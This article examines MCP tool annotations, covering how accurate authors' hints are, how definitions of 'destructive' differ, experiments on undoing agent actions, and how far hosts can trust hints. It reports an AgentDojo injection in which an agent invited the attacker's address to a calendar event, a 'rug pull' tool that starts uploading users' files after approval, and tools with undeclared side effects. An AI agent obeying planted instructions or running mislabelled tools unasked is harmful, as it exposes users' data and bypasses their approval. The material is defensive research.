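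Their software converts the hints into a level. A read-only tool becomes R0, and a tool that may write to the open world becomes R4. A closed-world tool that may write becomes R3 if it is destructive and R1 if it isn't. If a hint is missing, the software uses the protocol's default. The table shows the number of tools for each combination of hints and draft label.

| Hints, and the level they imply | Label R0 | Label R1 | Label R2 | Label R3 | Label R4 | Total |
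|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only (R0) | 280 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 292 |
| Non-destructive and closed-world (R1) | 1 | 7 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 18 |
| Destructive and closed-world (R3) | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 11 | 17 |
| May write, open-world (R4) | 22 | 16 | 11 | 32 | 73 | 154 |

The two levels match for 363 tools and differ for 118. The level based on the hints is more severe in 85 of those cases and milder in 33.

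The read-only hint agrees best with the labels. Of the 292 tools marked read-only, 280 were labeled R0, but ten were labeled R4. The combination of non-destructive and closed-world agrees much less well, with ten of the 18 tools that had both hints labeled R2 or higher. Under its default rule, Codex runs tools with this combination without asking.

Many of the differences wouldn't affect a host that only decides whether to ask. If it asks about everything at R2 or above, the hints and the labels lead to the same decision for 420 of the 481 tools. A host that followed the hints would skip a prompt that the labels call for in 20 cases and add an unnecessary one in 41.

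The labels are drafts, and Waghmare and Sufi don't treat them as ground truth, so none of these figures is an error rate. Sufi agreed with only about half of the labels checked in a review. Of the 34 reviewed tools with a draft label of R0, Sufi moved six to R2 or above, so some of the 280 apparent successes for the read-only hint may be labeling mistakes.

The review undermines the R1 matches even more. Since it kept only one of the 31 R1 labels, Sufi must have raised the labels of at least six of the seven tools for which hints and labels agree on R1. If he was right, almost none of the tools marked non-destructive and closed-world had calls that the agent could fully undo. But this conclusion rests on a few tools and a review that was not independent.

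In one of the suggestions Sufi saw, the AI wrongly proposed R0 for the browser tool browser_find, overlooking an option that names an output file. A tool author who set readOnlyHint from the tool's name would probably have missed that option too.

The 14 servers also don't represent the wider population well, because they come from a registry of reference and vendor servers, whose developers probably take more care than most. Yao and colleagues, who sampled the official registry much more broadly, also found destructive tools declared safe.

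### Descriptions that don't match the code

Reading a tool's code is a more direct check than comparing its hints with someone's label. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers, though they checked the tools' prose descriptions and not their hints. For each tool, their software gathered the main function and the helper functions it calls, and a language model compared this code with the tool's name, arguments and description.

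The model judged each tool twice, because its answer depended on whether it was asked if the description and code were consistent or if they were inconsistent. When the two answers differed, a further prompt had the model compare its explanations and decide.

This process found 1,907 inconsistent tools, or 11.2% of the 17,030 tools that had a description to check and 9.93% of all 19,200. Of the servers, 775 (35%) had at least one inconsistent tool, but 183 of those accounted for 60% of the cases.

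The true rate may be a little higher. Shi, Zhang and colleagues checked 400 of the verdicts by hand and found that eight of 200 "inconsistent" verdicts and five of 200 "consistent" ones were wrong. If those error rates hold throughout, about 13% of the tools with a description are inconsistent, because the missed cases among the 15,000 tools judged consistent outnumber the false alarms.

Most of these cases have little bearing on hints. In 75.2% of them, the main problem was that the tool's function didn't match its description, and the most common fault was claiming abilities that the code didn't have. For example, a tool described as searching local and cloud files might search only local ones. Its description would be misleading, but a read-only hint on it would still be correct.

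The other 24.8% had undeclared side effects as their main problem, which comes to roughly 470 tools, or 2.8% of those checked. One tool offered to convert a local PDF but uploaded the file to an outside service. Another promised to get the user's explicit approval before placing an order on an exchange, and then placed it without asking. (This tool counts as both an overclaim and an undeclared effect, so 2.8% probably understates how common such effects are.)

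A developer who leaves a side effect out of a tool's description may well forget it when setting readOnlyHint too, but could also write a careless description and still choose the hints carefully. These figures are therefore evidence that wrong hints are likely to exist, but they don't measure how common they are. An error also doesn't imply bad intent, since Shi, Zhang and colleagues point out that inconsistencies can arise when code changes and nobody updates the description.

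### What authors mean by "destructive"

Even a perfect audit of the code couldn't give a single error rate for destructiveHint, because authors work from different definitions. In the Model Context Protocol schema, a destructive update is the opposite of an additive one. IBM tells its users that the hint is a warning of "irreversible changes", and the textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has much the same definition.

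Other companies use broader definitions. *Tool Annotations*, from the sales software maker Outreach, applies the hint to a tool that "may modify or destroy data". Anthropic requires it on tools that modify or delete data. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* cover deletion, overwriting, cancellation, the removal of access, and irreversible messages and transactions. They also warn that being able to undo an action doesn't by itself justify setting the hint to false.

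The table shows the destructiveHint value that an author who took each definition literally would choose for three of the mail and file tools.

| Definition | send_mail | move_to_trash | empty_trash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification: not merely additive | false | true | true |
| IBM: may be irreversible | true | false | true |
| Outreach and Anthropic: modifies, destroys or deletes data | false | true | true |
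| OpenAI's guidelines: destructive or irreversible | true | true | true |

The definitions agree only about emptying the trash. IBM's definition is the most relevant to whether an action can be undone. It would distinguish the two trash tools, but a host could rely on that distinction only if the author was known to have used IBM's definition.

OpenAI's guidelines are probably the safest of these for a host that asks for confirmation only before using destructive tools, because send_mail would trigger a prompt. The drawback is that all three tools get the same value. OpenAI's *Reference* for developers has a narrower definition, which mentions only deleting or overwriting user data. A developer who had read that page but not the guidelines would set the hint to false on send_mail.

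Some published advice on tools that update records contradicts the specification. Nuxt's *Annotations & input examples*, a guide for users of the Nuxt web framework, suggests marking these tools as non-destructive and closed-world. Under the specification, a non-destructive tool only makes additive changes, and overwriting an old value isn't additive. A developer who follows this advice in good faith for a tool that keeps no earlier version will let Codex overwrite data without an approval prompt.

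Researchers run into the same difficulty. Yao and colleagues had two people check whether AI models had correctly classed tools as destructive. The reviewers were confident about 56 tools and disagreed with the models about five. In all five cases, the models had called the tool destructive, but the reviewers thought its action was reversible or harmless.

IBM and Nuxt give opposite examples of the idempotent hint, even though it should be less open to interpretation. IBM marks its sample tool for deleting a file as not idempotent and its sample tool for creating a user as idempotent. Nuxt marks deletion as idempotent and creation as not. Either could be right for a particular tool, since a service might refuse to create the same username twice. But a host deciding whether to retry a failed call would treat two similar tools in opposite ways if their developers had copied different examples.

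### Whether a company's own system is "open world"

Some documentation, including that of tidyverse (a family of packages for the R programming language), repeats the specification's examples for openWorldHint: a web search and a memory store. These examples are little help with the most common kind of business tool, which works on a customer's records in the supplier's own system.

Outreach marks all its tools as open-world because they connect to Outreach's backend. Nuxt marks all its patterns for creating, updating and deleting an application's own records as closed-world. According to OpenAI's guidelines, a tool confined to one private account or workspace may count as closed even if another company hosts it, since "connectivity alone does not determine this value". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* applies the open-world hint to services beyond the server's direct control, which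 would make Outreach's own backend closed.

These choices affect which calls need approval. Suppose two companies each offer a tool that adds a note to a customer's record. The two tools do the same thing, their effects are equally easy to undo, and both are correctly marked non-destructive. Codex would ask for approval before running the one whose author followed Outreach, but not before running the one whose author followed Nuxt.

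The same ambiguity may account for some of the mismatches that Waghmare and Sufi found. Their software rates every open-world tool that may write as irreversible (R4), so a server that followed Outreach's practice would get R4 for all its writes. Of the 154 tools that the hints placed at R4, 81 had a milder label. Some of their developers may have understood the tool but taken "open world" to mean anything on a network. Others may have omitted the hint, which defaults to open-world.

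Directories could reduce the confusion by enforcing one definition. In *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer whose submission had failed review suspected that the hints on one tool didn't match its behaviour. The tool creates a session on the company's backend, and it isn't obvious whether that counts as a change. OpenAI's current guidelines cover similar cases, since under them a tool that starts a stateful job or workflow isn't read-only.

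However, each directory can only enforce its own definition. A developer who wants to list a mail server with both OpenAI and Anthropic can set only one destructiveHint value on send_mail. OpenAI's guidelines call for "true", and Anthropic's wording doesn't clearly require it. Setting it to "true" should satisfy both, but if developers resolve every such doubt this way, nearly every tool that writes will be marked destructive, and the hint will give a host little information that readOnlyHint doesn't already provide.

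## Whether one declaration per tool can describe every call

Even if every developer agreed on what "destructive" means, one value would still have to cover every call to a tool. That is easy for a tool with a single narrow job, such as search_mail, but much harder for a general query tool, which runs whatever SQL (the standard database language) the model writes. The same tool can run "SELECT name FROM customers", which lists a company's customers, and "DELETE FROM customers", which erases them. An honest author has to declare that the tool may modify and destroy data, so a host that follows the hints asks the user before running either query.

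### What changes from one call to the next

Two calls to the same tool differ most obviously in their arguments, but other differences matter as much. In each row of this table, an agent uses one tool in two situations.

| What differs | Nothing to undo, or easy to undo | Hard or impossible to undo |
|---|---|---|
| The arguments | A query lists the customers | A query erases the customers, and there is no backup |
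| The state | The agent adds text to a file on a drive that keeps old versions | The drive keeps no old versions |
| Who has to undo it | The agent removes a colleague from a folder its user owns, and can add her back | The agent removes its own user from a folder that someone else owns |
| Later work | The agent creates a database table that nobody uses | A colleague has since put data in the table |
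| Who has seen the result | The agent shares a file and withdraws access before anyone opens it | The recipient has read the file |

Owiredu-Ashley (2026) gives the drive example in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* and notes that a list of reversible tools has to be redone for each environment.

Before a host forwards a call, it can read the arguments and sometimes look up the state and the user's permissions. It can't check later work or later readers, because they don't exist yet. A rating made for one call can therefore settle the first three rows, but it is only a forecast for the last two.

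The registry built by Waghmare and Sufi gives a rough idea of how often arguments change a tool's level. Their tests cover 58 rules, spread across 40 tools, that lower the level for particular arguments, such as a file editor's preview option. Tools already rated R0 can't go lower. Of the 203 other tools, about one in five has such a rule. The true share may be higher, because someone has to notice the safe form of a call before writing a rule for it.

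### Undoing a call after someone else has worked

Waghmare and Sufi ran several experiments on common ways of undoing a call, including the file restoration described earlier, which erased a second writer's work. For files, they tested every combination of three methods of undoing an edit, four scenarios and four versions of a text file, for a total of 48 trials. For Git and SQLite, they called six tools on unmodified MCP servers in 16 scenarios, each with two sets of test data. They repeated all of those 32 trials and got the same results.

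The table shows the results when a colleague did some work between the agent's call and the attempt to undo it. All trials of a given kind had the same result (four out of four for files, two out of two for the rest).

| Agent's action | Colleague's later work | Method of undoing | Agent's change gone? | Colleague's work kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits a file | Edits another paragraph | Restore the saved copy | Yes | No |
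| Edits a file | Edits another paragraph | Restore only if the file hasn't changed since | No | Yes |
| Edits a file | Edits another paragraph | Three-way merge | Yes | Yes |
| Creates a table | Adds a row | Drop the table | Yes | No |
| Creates a table | Adds a row | Check for later work before dropping | No | Yes |
| Commits code | Commits more code on top | Move the branch back one commit | No | No |
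| Commits code | Commits more code on top | Move back only if the agent's commit is the latest | No | Yes |
| Updates a row | Updates a different row | Write the old values back | Yes | Yes |

Moving the branch back one commit removed the colleague's commit instead of the agent's, because hers was now the latest. Her file was still on disk.

Dropping the table and restoring the saved file both brought back the exact state before the agent acted, but both also destroyed a colleague's work. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that a recovery test should check separately that the mistake is gone and that later legitimate changes survived.

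If an agent applies action a to state s and a colleague then applies action b, the state becomes b(a(s)). Restoring a copy saved before the agent's call brings back s, which is also what the planning definition of a reverse plan requires. The user usually wants b(s), which keeps the colleague's work without the agent's mistake. The states s and b(s) are the same only if the colleague's action changes nothing.

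Sometimes b(s) doesn't exist. A colleague can't add a row to a table that was never created, so undoing the table's creation can't preserve the row. The same problem occurs when a colleague rewrites a sentence the agent has just written. This is why the merge left the file alone when both edits fell on the same line. A person then has to decide which version to keep.

The tests were small, and the colleague always finished before the undo began, so they don't cover someone typing while the file is being restored. Waghmare and Sufi also chose the scenarios to probe particular claims, so the counts can't be read as failure rates. But one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a tool's calls can always be undone, and the tests provide that.

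### Labels that fit some calls and not others

Other trials involved no colleague and changed only the starting state. The draft registry rates git_commit as R1, meaning fully restorable, because a "soft reset" moves the branch back and leaves the files as they are. The reset worked for an ordinary commit. Waghmare and Sufi then had the agent commit in the middle of a merge, when Git keeps markers recording that two branches are being joined. The soft reset restored the branch, the staged changes and the files in both trials, but the markers were gone. Without them, Git would not record that the next commit joined two branches.

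The git_reset tool, which removes staged changes (those set to go into the next commit), had a similar weakness. Adding the file again restored the earlier state if all of its changes had been staged, but if only some had been, it staged them all.

At the other extreme, the registry labels write_query, the SQLite server's tool for changing data, as R4 (irreversible). The server makes each update permanent before it replies, so a later ROLLBACK command, which only cancels unfinished changes, had no effect. The test software could still restore the old values when it had saved them beforehand. Both labels are defensible as summaries of a tool, but git_commit was harder to undo in one state than its label suggests, and write_query could be undone when the old values had been saved.

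The browser experiment shows that a tool's author may know little about the state a call acts on. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into a test page, closed the tab and tried to recover the text. They ran 46 cases each in Chromium and Firefox and 20 in Safari, and repeated every case. When the draft was in a plain text box and the page saved nothing, reopening the tab restored the exact draft in Chromium and Firefox, but the box was empty in Safari. When the page saved the text after every change, all three browsers recovered it. All three lost an unsaved draft in a rich-text editor, which allows formatting such as bold and headings.

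The browsers may not fully explain the different results. Safari ran in a normal desktop window while the other two ran without one, and the method of reopening the tab also differed. The cause hardly matters to the developer of a tool that closes tabs, because the developer can't know which browser a user will have or how the page stores its drafts.

### Rating the call instead of the tool

Some researchers attach the rating to each call rather than to the tool. A hint h(t) depends only on the tool t, while a per-call rating r(t, x, s) also depends on the call's arguments x and the current state s.

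Owiredu-Ashley's severity scale rates an agent's actions partly by the tool used and partly by whom the call affects. It grades actions in AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in an agent's simulated mail, calendar and files. The scale runs from L0, no harm, to L6, a chain of increasingly harmful actions. A reversible change that affects only the user is L2, an irreversible one is L3, an effect on another person is L4, and granting someone access is L5. When an agent calls one of the ten tools that can change something, software looks up the tool in a small table, then reads the arguments or the calendar to see whether the call affects anyone else. Creating an event is therefore L2 for a private reminder and L4 with an outside guest.

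In one test, this caught an attack that a label on the tool would have missed. After a defence removed the email tool, the benchmark's measure of successful attacks fell from 40% to zero. But in one of the 55 defended runs, the agent created a calendar event containing the message and invited the attacker's address. At the tool level, creating an event is additive and easy to reverse, and only the guest list showed that this call was an attack.

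The scale only partly accounts for differences between calls, because reversibility is still fixed for each tool. Deleting any file counts as irreversible. The software also grades calls afterwards, and counts one as harmful only if its arguments match the attacker's known goal, information a host doesn't have in advance. A host could still use the check on who else is affected, since the guest list is in the call.

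It might not need a hand-written table, either. Owiredu-Ashley gave three language models the scale and a plain log of each run, and their grades matched the software's in 86%, 90% and 97% of 188 runs. But half of those runs were harmless, and all three models graded every L6 chain as L4.

In *Do I Need the Cloud?*, Younesi (2026) sets the whole risk rating separately for each call. The paper covers agents that run a small language model on the user's device and hand difficult steps to a larger one. Each proposed call gets a risk tier from R0 to R3, and the system requires more confidence before the small model can carry out a call at R2 or above. Two calls to the same tool, such as a narrow search and a bulk export, can get different tiers. Younesi treats MCP hints as untrusted and combines them with the operator's rules.

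The tiers share their names with the first four Reversibility Classes but belong to a different scale.

| Tier | Meaning in Younesi's scale | Example call | Same or similar call in Reversibility Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Reads only | Search the calendar | R0 |
| R1 | Reversible, with little impact | Save a draft | R1 |
| R2 | Visible to outsiders, or affects money or privacy | Email an outsider | R4 |
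| R3 | Destructive or hard to reverse | Permanently delete a file | R4 |

A host that confused the two would assume it could compensate for an email marked R2 at a known cost. Younesi's scale also combines how far an effect spreads with how hard it is to reverse. That suits deciding which model to trust, but it makes the scale a poor guide to whether an action can be undone.

There is little evidence yet that the tiers improve an agent's decisions. With the same share of steps going to the larger model, the system completed 82.7% of 52 test tasks both with and without the risk information. It carried out two wrong calls at R2 or above with the information and three without it. Younesi doesn't claim a benefit from this. The experiment also tested when to call a larger model, not when to ask a person.

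### Labelling a tool by its worst case

Defenders of hints have a straightforward reply, which is that a label needn't describe every call if it describes the worst one. In the notation above,

h(t) = max r(t, x, s), taken over all arguments x and states s

MCP's wording already suggests a worst-case reading, since destructiveHint means only that a tool *may* destroy something. SamMorrowDrums, who wrote SEP-1862, the proposal for hints on individual calls, also says the static hints are meant to represent the worst case. A correct worst-case label never gives false reassurance, and a host can use it without parsing SQL.

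The price is in prompts. Take a query tool that handles 100 calls, five of them irreversible, and keep the earlier assumptions that one call in 50 is unwanted, that people notice half of those when asked, and that an unwanted irreversible call is as bad as 1,000 prompts. The expected cost, counted in prompts, is

- 100 + 50 = 150 if the host asks every time
- 0 + 100 = 100 if it never asks
- 5 + 50 = 55 if it asks only about the five irreversible calls

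The first number in each sum is for the prompts, and the second is the expected loss from irreversible mistakes. With one label for the whole tool, the host must choose between the first two policies, and here the worst-case label leads it to the one with the higher total. On these assumptions, asking every time has a lower total than never asking only if more than a tenth of the calls are irreversible. The comparison is also biased toward the worst-case label, because it assumes that people read the hundredth prompt as carefully as the first.

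SamMorrowDrums mentions a further cost, which is that models may avoid tools marked "destructive" even when they only need to read something.

The worst-case label is still right where a mistake would be disastrous. If an unwanted deletion is as bad as 10,000 prompts, asking every time is as bad as 600 prompts, and never asking is as bad as 1,000. A host that could identify the five dangerous calls and ask only about those would still do slightly better, at 505.

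If a worst-case label covers everything that might happen after a call, almost every tool that writes must be labelled irreversible, because a colleague might build on a new table or read a shared draft within minutes. A tool author who wants the label to distinguish between tools has to leave out some bad cases, and a host can't see which ones.

### Splitting a tool into narrower ones

Developers can also design tools so that one label fits every call. Anthropic requires this for its connector directory. Its reviewers reject a catch-all tool that accepts both safe and unsafe HTTP methods, even if the tool's description explains the difference. Developers must put reading and writing in separate tools, and ideally separate creating, updating and deleting as well. This reduces confirmation prompts, because Claude can run read-only tools without confirming each call, whereas destructive tools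 always require confirmation.

If 90 of the query tool's 100 calls only read, a separate reading tool removes the 90 prompts that the worst-case label would trigger for them. The SQLite server in Waghmare and Sufi's tests makes this split, with separate read_query and write_query tools. The split also helps with enforcement, because the server can give the reading tool a database account that isn't allowed to write.

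Splitting a tool works less well for distinguishing one write from another. The write_query tool can correct one customer's address or overwrite every address in the table. Separate tools for inserting, updating and deleting would still leave both actions in the update tool, because they differ in the condition that selects the rows.

The number of tools can also grow quickly. A calendar tool might have options to notify the guests, to cover a whole recurring series and to delete permanently. If each option affects whether the call can be undone, giving every combination its own tool takes up to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 tools. The model then has to read all their descriptions and choose the right one, which probably introduces some new mistakes. A sensible author would make permanent deletion a separate tool and leave the other options as arguments.

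Splitting the tool could not have separated the two git_commit cases, because the agent makes the same call in both and only the repository's state differs. Splitting turns an argument into part of a tool's name, so it can only separate calls whose arguments differ.

### Hints evaluated at run time

SEP-1862 would let authors give hints for individual calls without splitting a broad tool into narrower ones. In its example, a tool called manage_files can read or delete, so its static hints mark it as destructive. Before a call, the host sends the arguments to the server. If they give the action as "read", the server replies that this call is read-only, and the host can skip the confirmation prompt. Hosts that don't support this exchange keep using the static hints, and a host that wouldn't prompt anyway doesn't need to send the request.

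A server could also take the state into account, for example by checking whether a merge is pending. The answer might be out of date by the time the call arrives, although the gap would usually be short. A bigger worry is that the host sends the arguments before the user has approved anything. If they contain a stolen account number, the request for hints has already disclosed it to the server. A host would be wise to use the exchange only with servers it would trust with that data, and to apply its own rules to the arguments when dealing with other servers.

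Model Context Protocol's maintainers said in March 2026 that the new interest group on annotations would consider whether some hints should be evaluated at run time. The group's charter, published in April, lists this as an open question and puts SEP-1862 on the agenda, but the group can only make recommendations. The protocol's next release is scheduled for 30 March 2027, according to the announcement of its new release cycle. In a regular cycle, a proposal has to be final two and a half months before the release, which would be mid-January. A proposal that misses the March release would have to wait until late September.

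Elicitation already lets a server ask the user for input during a particular call, so a query tool's developer could have the server request confirmation for a DELETE but not for a SELECT. But elicitation can only add prompts. The host will already have prompted the user about the SELECT because of the tool's static hints, unless the developer falsely marks the whole tool as read-only.

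## How much a hint is worth given who wrote it

A host can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far to believe a tool's read-only hint, if someone has estimated how often authors put the hint on tools that are safe to run unasked, and how often on tools that aren't. Waghmare and Sufi compared the hints on 481 tools with draft labels, which gives a first estimate of both rates. But those tools come from reference and vendor servers, and the hint on a less familiar tool may come from a template, a script or someone who has never seen the code.

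### What a read-only hint does to the odds

Waghmare and Sufi put 150 of the 481 tools at R2 or higher, the levels at which their software asks for approval. Before reading any hint, a host that picked one of these tools at random would therefore have a 31.2% chance of picking one that calls for a prompt. Authors had put the read-only hint on 10 of those 150 tools (6.7%) and on 282 of the other 331 (85.2%). The hint is about 13 times as common among the tools that a host could run unasked, so it divides the odds by about 13:

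(150 / 331) × (10 / 150) / (282 / 331) = 10 / 282 ≈ 0.035

Odds of 0.035 to 1 are a probability of 3.4%. A host could get the same figure by counting, since 10 of the 292 tools marked read-only are at R2 or higher. Working through the odds takes longer, but it separates the mix of tools from their authors' annotation habits, so a host can change one without changing the other.

The remaining hints are much weaker evidence. Of the 189 tools not marked read-only, 140 (74%) are at R2 or higher. Among those marked both non-destructive and closed-world, the share is still 56%.

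Now suppose that some authors mark every tool read-only, out of carelessness or to spare their users the prompts. Write λ for the share of all tools that these authors supply, and assume that their tools are otherwise like everyone else's. The hint then appears on

- λ + (1 − λ) × 0.067 of the tools at R2 or higher
- λ + (1 − λ) × 0.852 of the others

If λ is 10%, these shares are 16.0% and 86.7%, so the hint divides the odds by only 5.4 and the estimate rises to 7.7%. If λ is 50%, the estimate is 20.7%. If every author marks everything read-only, both shares are 100% and the hint leaves the host's estimate unchanged at 31.2%.

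A dishonest author has the most reason to mislabel harmful tools, so it may be too optimistic to assume an ordinary mix of tools. If every tool from the careless or dishonest 10% belonged at R2 or higher, the estimate would be 18% instead of 7.7%.

### When the hint justifies skipping the prompt

Let c be the cost of a prompt and p the probability that the tool belongs at R2 or higher. Let V be the loss that a prompt would prevent, on average, each time the host calls such a tool. Asking costs c every time. Not asking costs V with probability p, or p × V on average. The host should therefore ask when

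p × V > c, or equivalently V / c > 1 / p

| Share of tools from authors who mark everything read-only | Chance that a tool marked read-only belongs at R2 or higher | Ask if a prompt would prevent a loss greater than |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 29 prompts |
| 10% | 7.7% | 13 prompts |
| 50% | 20.7% | 5 prompts |
| All | 31.2% | 3 prompts |

This is a shorter form of the earlier rule, because V combines the size of the loss with the chances that the user doesn't want the call and notices in time. On the earlier assumptions, V is a hundredth of the damage from an unwanted call. If that damage is worth 1,000 prompts, V is 10 prompts, and the host should skip the prompt in the first two rows and ask in the last two. If it is worth 2,000 prompts, V is 20, and one careless author in ten is enough to change the decision.

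These figures illustrate a method and shouldn't be used as settings. They rest on only ten mislabelled tools, so chance alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 2% to 6%, or outside that range, since tools on the same server probably share mistakes. The draft labels are a bigger problem. If the 280 read-only tools at R0 contain mistakes at the rate Sufi's review found (six in 34), about 49 more belong at R2 or higher, and the estimate would be 20% instead of 3.4%. Uncertainty about the labels therefore matters about as much as whether half the authors are careless. But each label covers a tool's broadest effect, so the risk from any single call is often lower.

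### Who writes the hints

MCP's annotations have no field for who chose a value or how, so a host receives the same "true" whether an engineer set it after reading the code or a script generated it from the tool's name alone.

The server's author is the obvious source of a hint and usually knows the most about the tool, but may set the hint only because a directory requires it. OpenAI requires an explicit true or false for three of the hints on every tool in its directory, including destructiveHint on read-only tools, where MCP gives that hint no meaning. In Afsar's random draw, every server with tools had hints on all of them or on none, so the presence of a hint is some evidence about the developer but very little about the tool.

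The publisher behind 45% of the tools in the census by Trofimov and Novikov apparently used a template for its annotations. When a publisher gives every tool the same values, those values can't distinguish its tools from one another, even if they are all correct. A host would learn more by testing a few of these tools than by reading the same four hints on all 44,000.

Some hints are guessed from the tool's name. PraisonAI's *MCP Tool Annotations Module*, part of the manual for an agent-building toolkit, describes a function that does this. The words "show", "list", "get", "read", "search", "find" and "query" suggest a read-only tool. "Set", "update" and "configure" suggest an idempotent one, and "memory", "session", "config" and "local" suggest a closed-world one. The function labels search_mail correctly, but it would also mark a general query tool and browser_find as read-only, although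 both can write. Even a correct guess gives the host no new information, because the host can already read the name.

StackOne, which computes hints in bulk, marks an action as read-only if all its declared effects are "read" or "search", and as destructive if any of them is "delete". Every action is open-world. These rules lose a good deal:

- Saving a draft and sending an email would both count as "write", so they would get identical hints.
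- Overwriting a record would also be a "write", and so non-destructive, although MCP reserves that value for additive updates.
- StackOne's own example of a run_query action has the effect "execute". Under the published rule it comes out as non-destructive unless the developer overrides the result.

Codex would still ask before run_query, because the action is marked open-world. A host that asks only about destructive tools would run it.

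People who run the software between the host and the server can change hints too. IBM's gateway allows this, and Speakeasy lets users of its platform edit the hints on other companies' tools. An administrator can then apply one definition of "destructive" across every server, which unconnected authors won't do. The administrator also has to notice when a tool changes and the edited hint no longer fits.

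Other companies ignore the author's labels and write their own. PolicyLayer, which sells a gateway that checks calls against a customer's rules, has classified more than 18,000 tools from their names, descriptions and input schemas. The author wrote those too, so PolicyLayer's claim that this is verification beyond what authors report about themselves is only partly true. The method can catch a tool called delete_file that is marked read-only, but it can't catch a false label if the author has made the name, description and schema match it.

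Language models could do this work for far more tools, but the evidence so far suggests they judge risk poorly from documentation alone. *Contract2Tool* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) had several models infer a "contract" for each of 100 invented tools, stating what the tool requires, what it produces and how risky it is. From the name alone, the models chose the right risk level 63% of the time on average. Adding a description raised this to 67%, and adding the input schema and documentation left it there. The models evidently used the extra material, because their score for what a tool requires rose from 0.77 to 1.00. Babu and Iyer point out that risk depends on the user's intent, permissions and company policy, none of which a tool's documentation contains.

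If a yes-or-no risk label were right two-thirds of the time, whether the true answer was yes or no, a reassuring value would lower the 31.2% to about 18%. The read-only hint produced a much larger shift among the 481 tools.

Babu and Iyer got better contracts by adding records of tool calls, with the state before and after each one. Agents that used the best of these contracts to choose tools completed 98% of their tasks, compared with 99% with contracts written by hand. But every tool call was simulated, and the test measured whether agents picked the right tool, so it doesn't show that the risk labels were good enough to replace a prompt. Babu and Iyer want people to review the contracts of tools that send, delete or share things.

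### Who can vouch for a hint

Checking a hint once can protect every later call. If V is still 10 prompts and a host will call a tool marked read-only 100 times, trusting a wrong hint loses 100 × (10 − 1) = 900 prompts' worth more than prompting each time. If the hint has a 3.4% chance of being wrong, a reliable check is worth about 31 prompts of effort, and at 7.7% it is worth nearly 70. Few users would put that much effort into checking one tool, but a directory can check it once for all its users.

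Bharti (2026) explains in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* that the official MCP registry ties each server's name to a GitHub account or a verified web domain, which offers some assurance about who publishes the server. The registry's entries contain a description of at most 100 characters and no list of tools, so they contain no hints to check.

Signatures establish where a program came from. When a customer deploys a server from Stacklok's registry, the company takes a fingerprint of the packaged program, looks for signatures, and confirms that the program was built from the expected source code. This rules out a tampered copy, but an author can still sign a program that has a false hint. Stacklok's post calls checking hints against the code a "natural next step", yet the questions and answers at the end describe the check as already done. A customer would want to know which is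 right before relying on the check to skip prompts.

The directories run by OpenAI and Anthropic come closest to vouching for hints, though their rules differ.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Hints that every tool needs | An explicit value for readOnlyHint, destructiveHint and openWorldHint | readOnlyHint or destructiveHint, whichever applies, and a title |
| Review | Automated scans or manual reviews | An automatic scan, plus a test of each tool for "Verified" listings |
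| When a developer changes a tool | The old definition stays in use until the new one passes automated checks | The change takes effect when the developer deploys it |

OpenAI checks whether hints match a tool's behaviour. Its *Remote MCP server review requirements* lists mismatches among the common reasons for rejection, and the notice quoted in *Clarification needed on rejection feedback* gave that reason. In the review requirements, OpenAI also asks developers to justify each value, but its plugin guidelines no longer include that request and let developers appeal objections from the automated review. A justification never replaces the hint, so a tool that a developer calls "functionally read-only" still counts as one that writes if its server sends readOnlyHint as false.

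OpenAI's guidelines also require a separate tool, with its own hints, for each operation that the model can call. Otherwise, a developer could list one harmless-looking tool that looks up and runs any of a hundred hidden operations.

Anthropic lists a server as a "Community" connector after an automatic scan. It may then choose some of the more useful servers for a "Verified" review, in which people try each tool. To pass, a tool must return a successful response when called with valid arguments, and its description must match what it does. This functional test is good at finding broken tools, but a tool that returns the right answer and also writes something elsewhere might well pass. Anthropic warns that verification "isn't a security audit".

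The label also doesn't change how a connector's tools run, so a read-only hint can remove the prompt on a Community connector too. But hosts could use these existing labels to apply the graduated trust that the Model Context Protocol maintainers suggested. For instance, a host could accept a read-only hint from a Verified connector but prompt on the first few calls to a Community one.

### What an audit of the code can find

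*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents a program that examines servers in two ways. Static analysis searches the source code and tool descriptions for signs of risky abilities, such as a command that opens a file for writing. Dynamic analysis runs the server in a sandbox, sends it hostile inputs, and records the files, commands and network connections it uses. In a test on nine deliberately vulnerable servers, static analysis flagged two and dynamic analysis flagged all nine.

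This comparison is weaker evidence for running code over reading it than it appears, because the seven servers that static analysis missed were written in JavaScript and the analyser reads only Python. Both methods worked on the two Python servers. The set contained no harmless servers, so a program that flagged everything would also have scored nine out of nine. Five of the JavaScript servers got the same risk score, 60.7, although one had malicious tools and another had only outdated components. Perhaps much of that score came from something they had in common, such as how they start up.

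False alarms are a known weakness of such tools. Afsar cites a study by Chen and colleagues in which a manual check confirmed fewer than half of a sample of alerts from existing MCP scanners.

Huang and colleagues don't compare their findings with hints, but an auditor could. If a tool marked read-only writes a file in the sandbox, the hint is probably wrong. A run with no writes is weaker evidence that the hint is right, because the tool may write only with an argument that nobody tried. Sandbox runs are also weak evidence of whether an effect can be undone, because a sandbox, like a network rule, can't easily distinguish saving a draft from sending a message.

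An auditor also has to decide what counts as a change. Shi, Zhang and colleagues, who want registries to compare descriptions with code before listing a server, describe a weather tool that looks up a forecast but also saves the city in the user's history, updates a profile and reports the query to an analytics service. Many developers would call that tool read-only in good faith. Under OpenAI's review requirements, even writing a log is a reason to set the read-only hint to false. An auditor who applied this literally would reject the hint on most hosted tools, since web services routinely log requests, but one who ignored logs might miss a tool that quietly records everything a user asks.

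### When a tool changes after approval

An audit or approval covers a tool as it was at the time. *ETDI* (2025) describes a wallpaper tool that users have already approved. Its author then changes it to search their documents for financial files and upload them, but keeps the same name and version number. Security researchers call this a "rug pull". *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, attributes the problem to the protocol having no integrity check for tool definitions, and adds that hosts didn't alert users when a definition changed.

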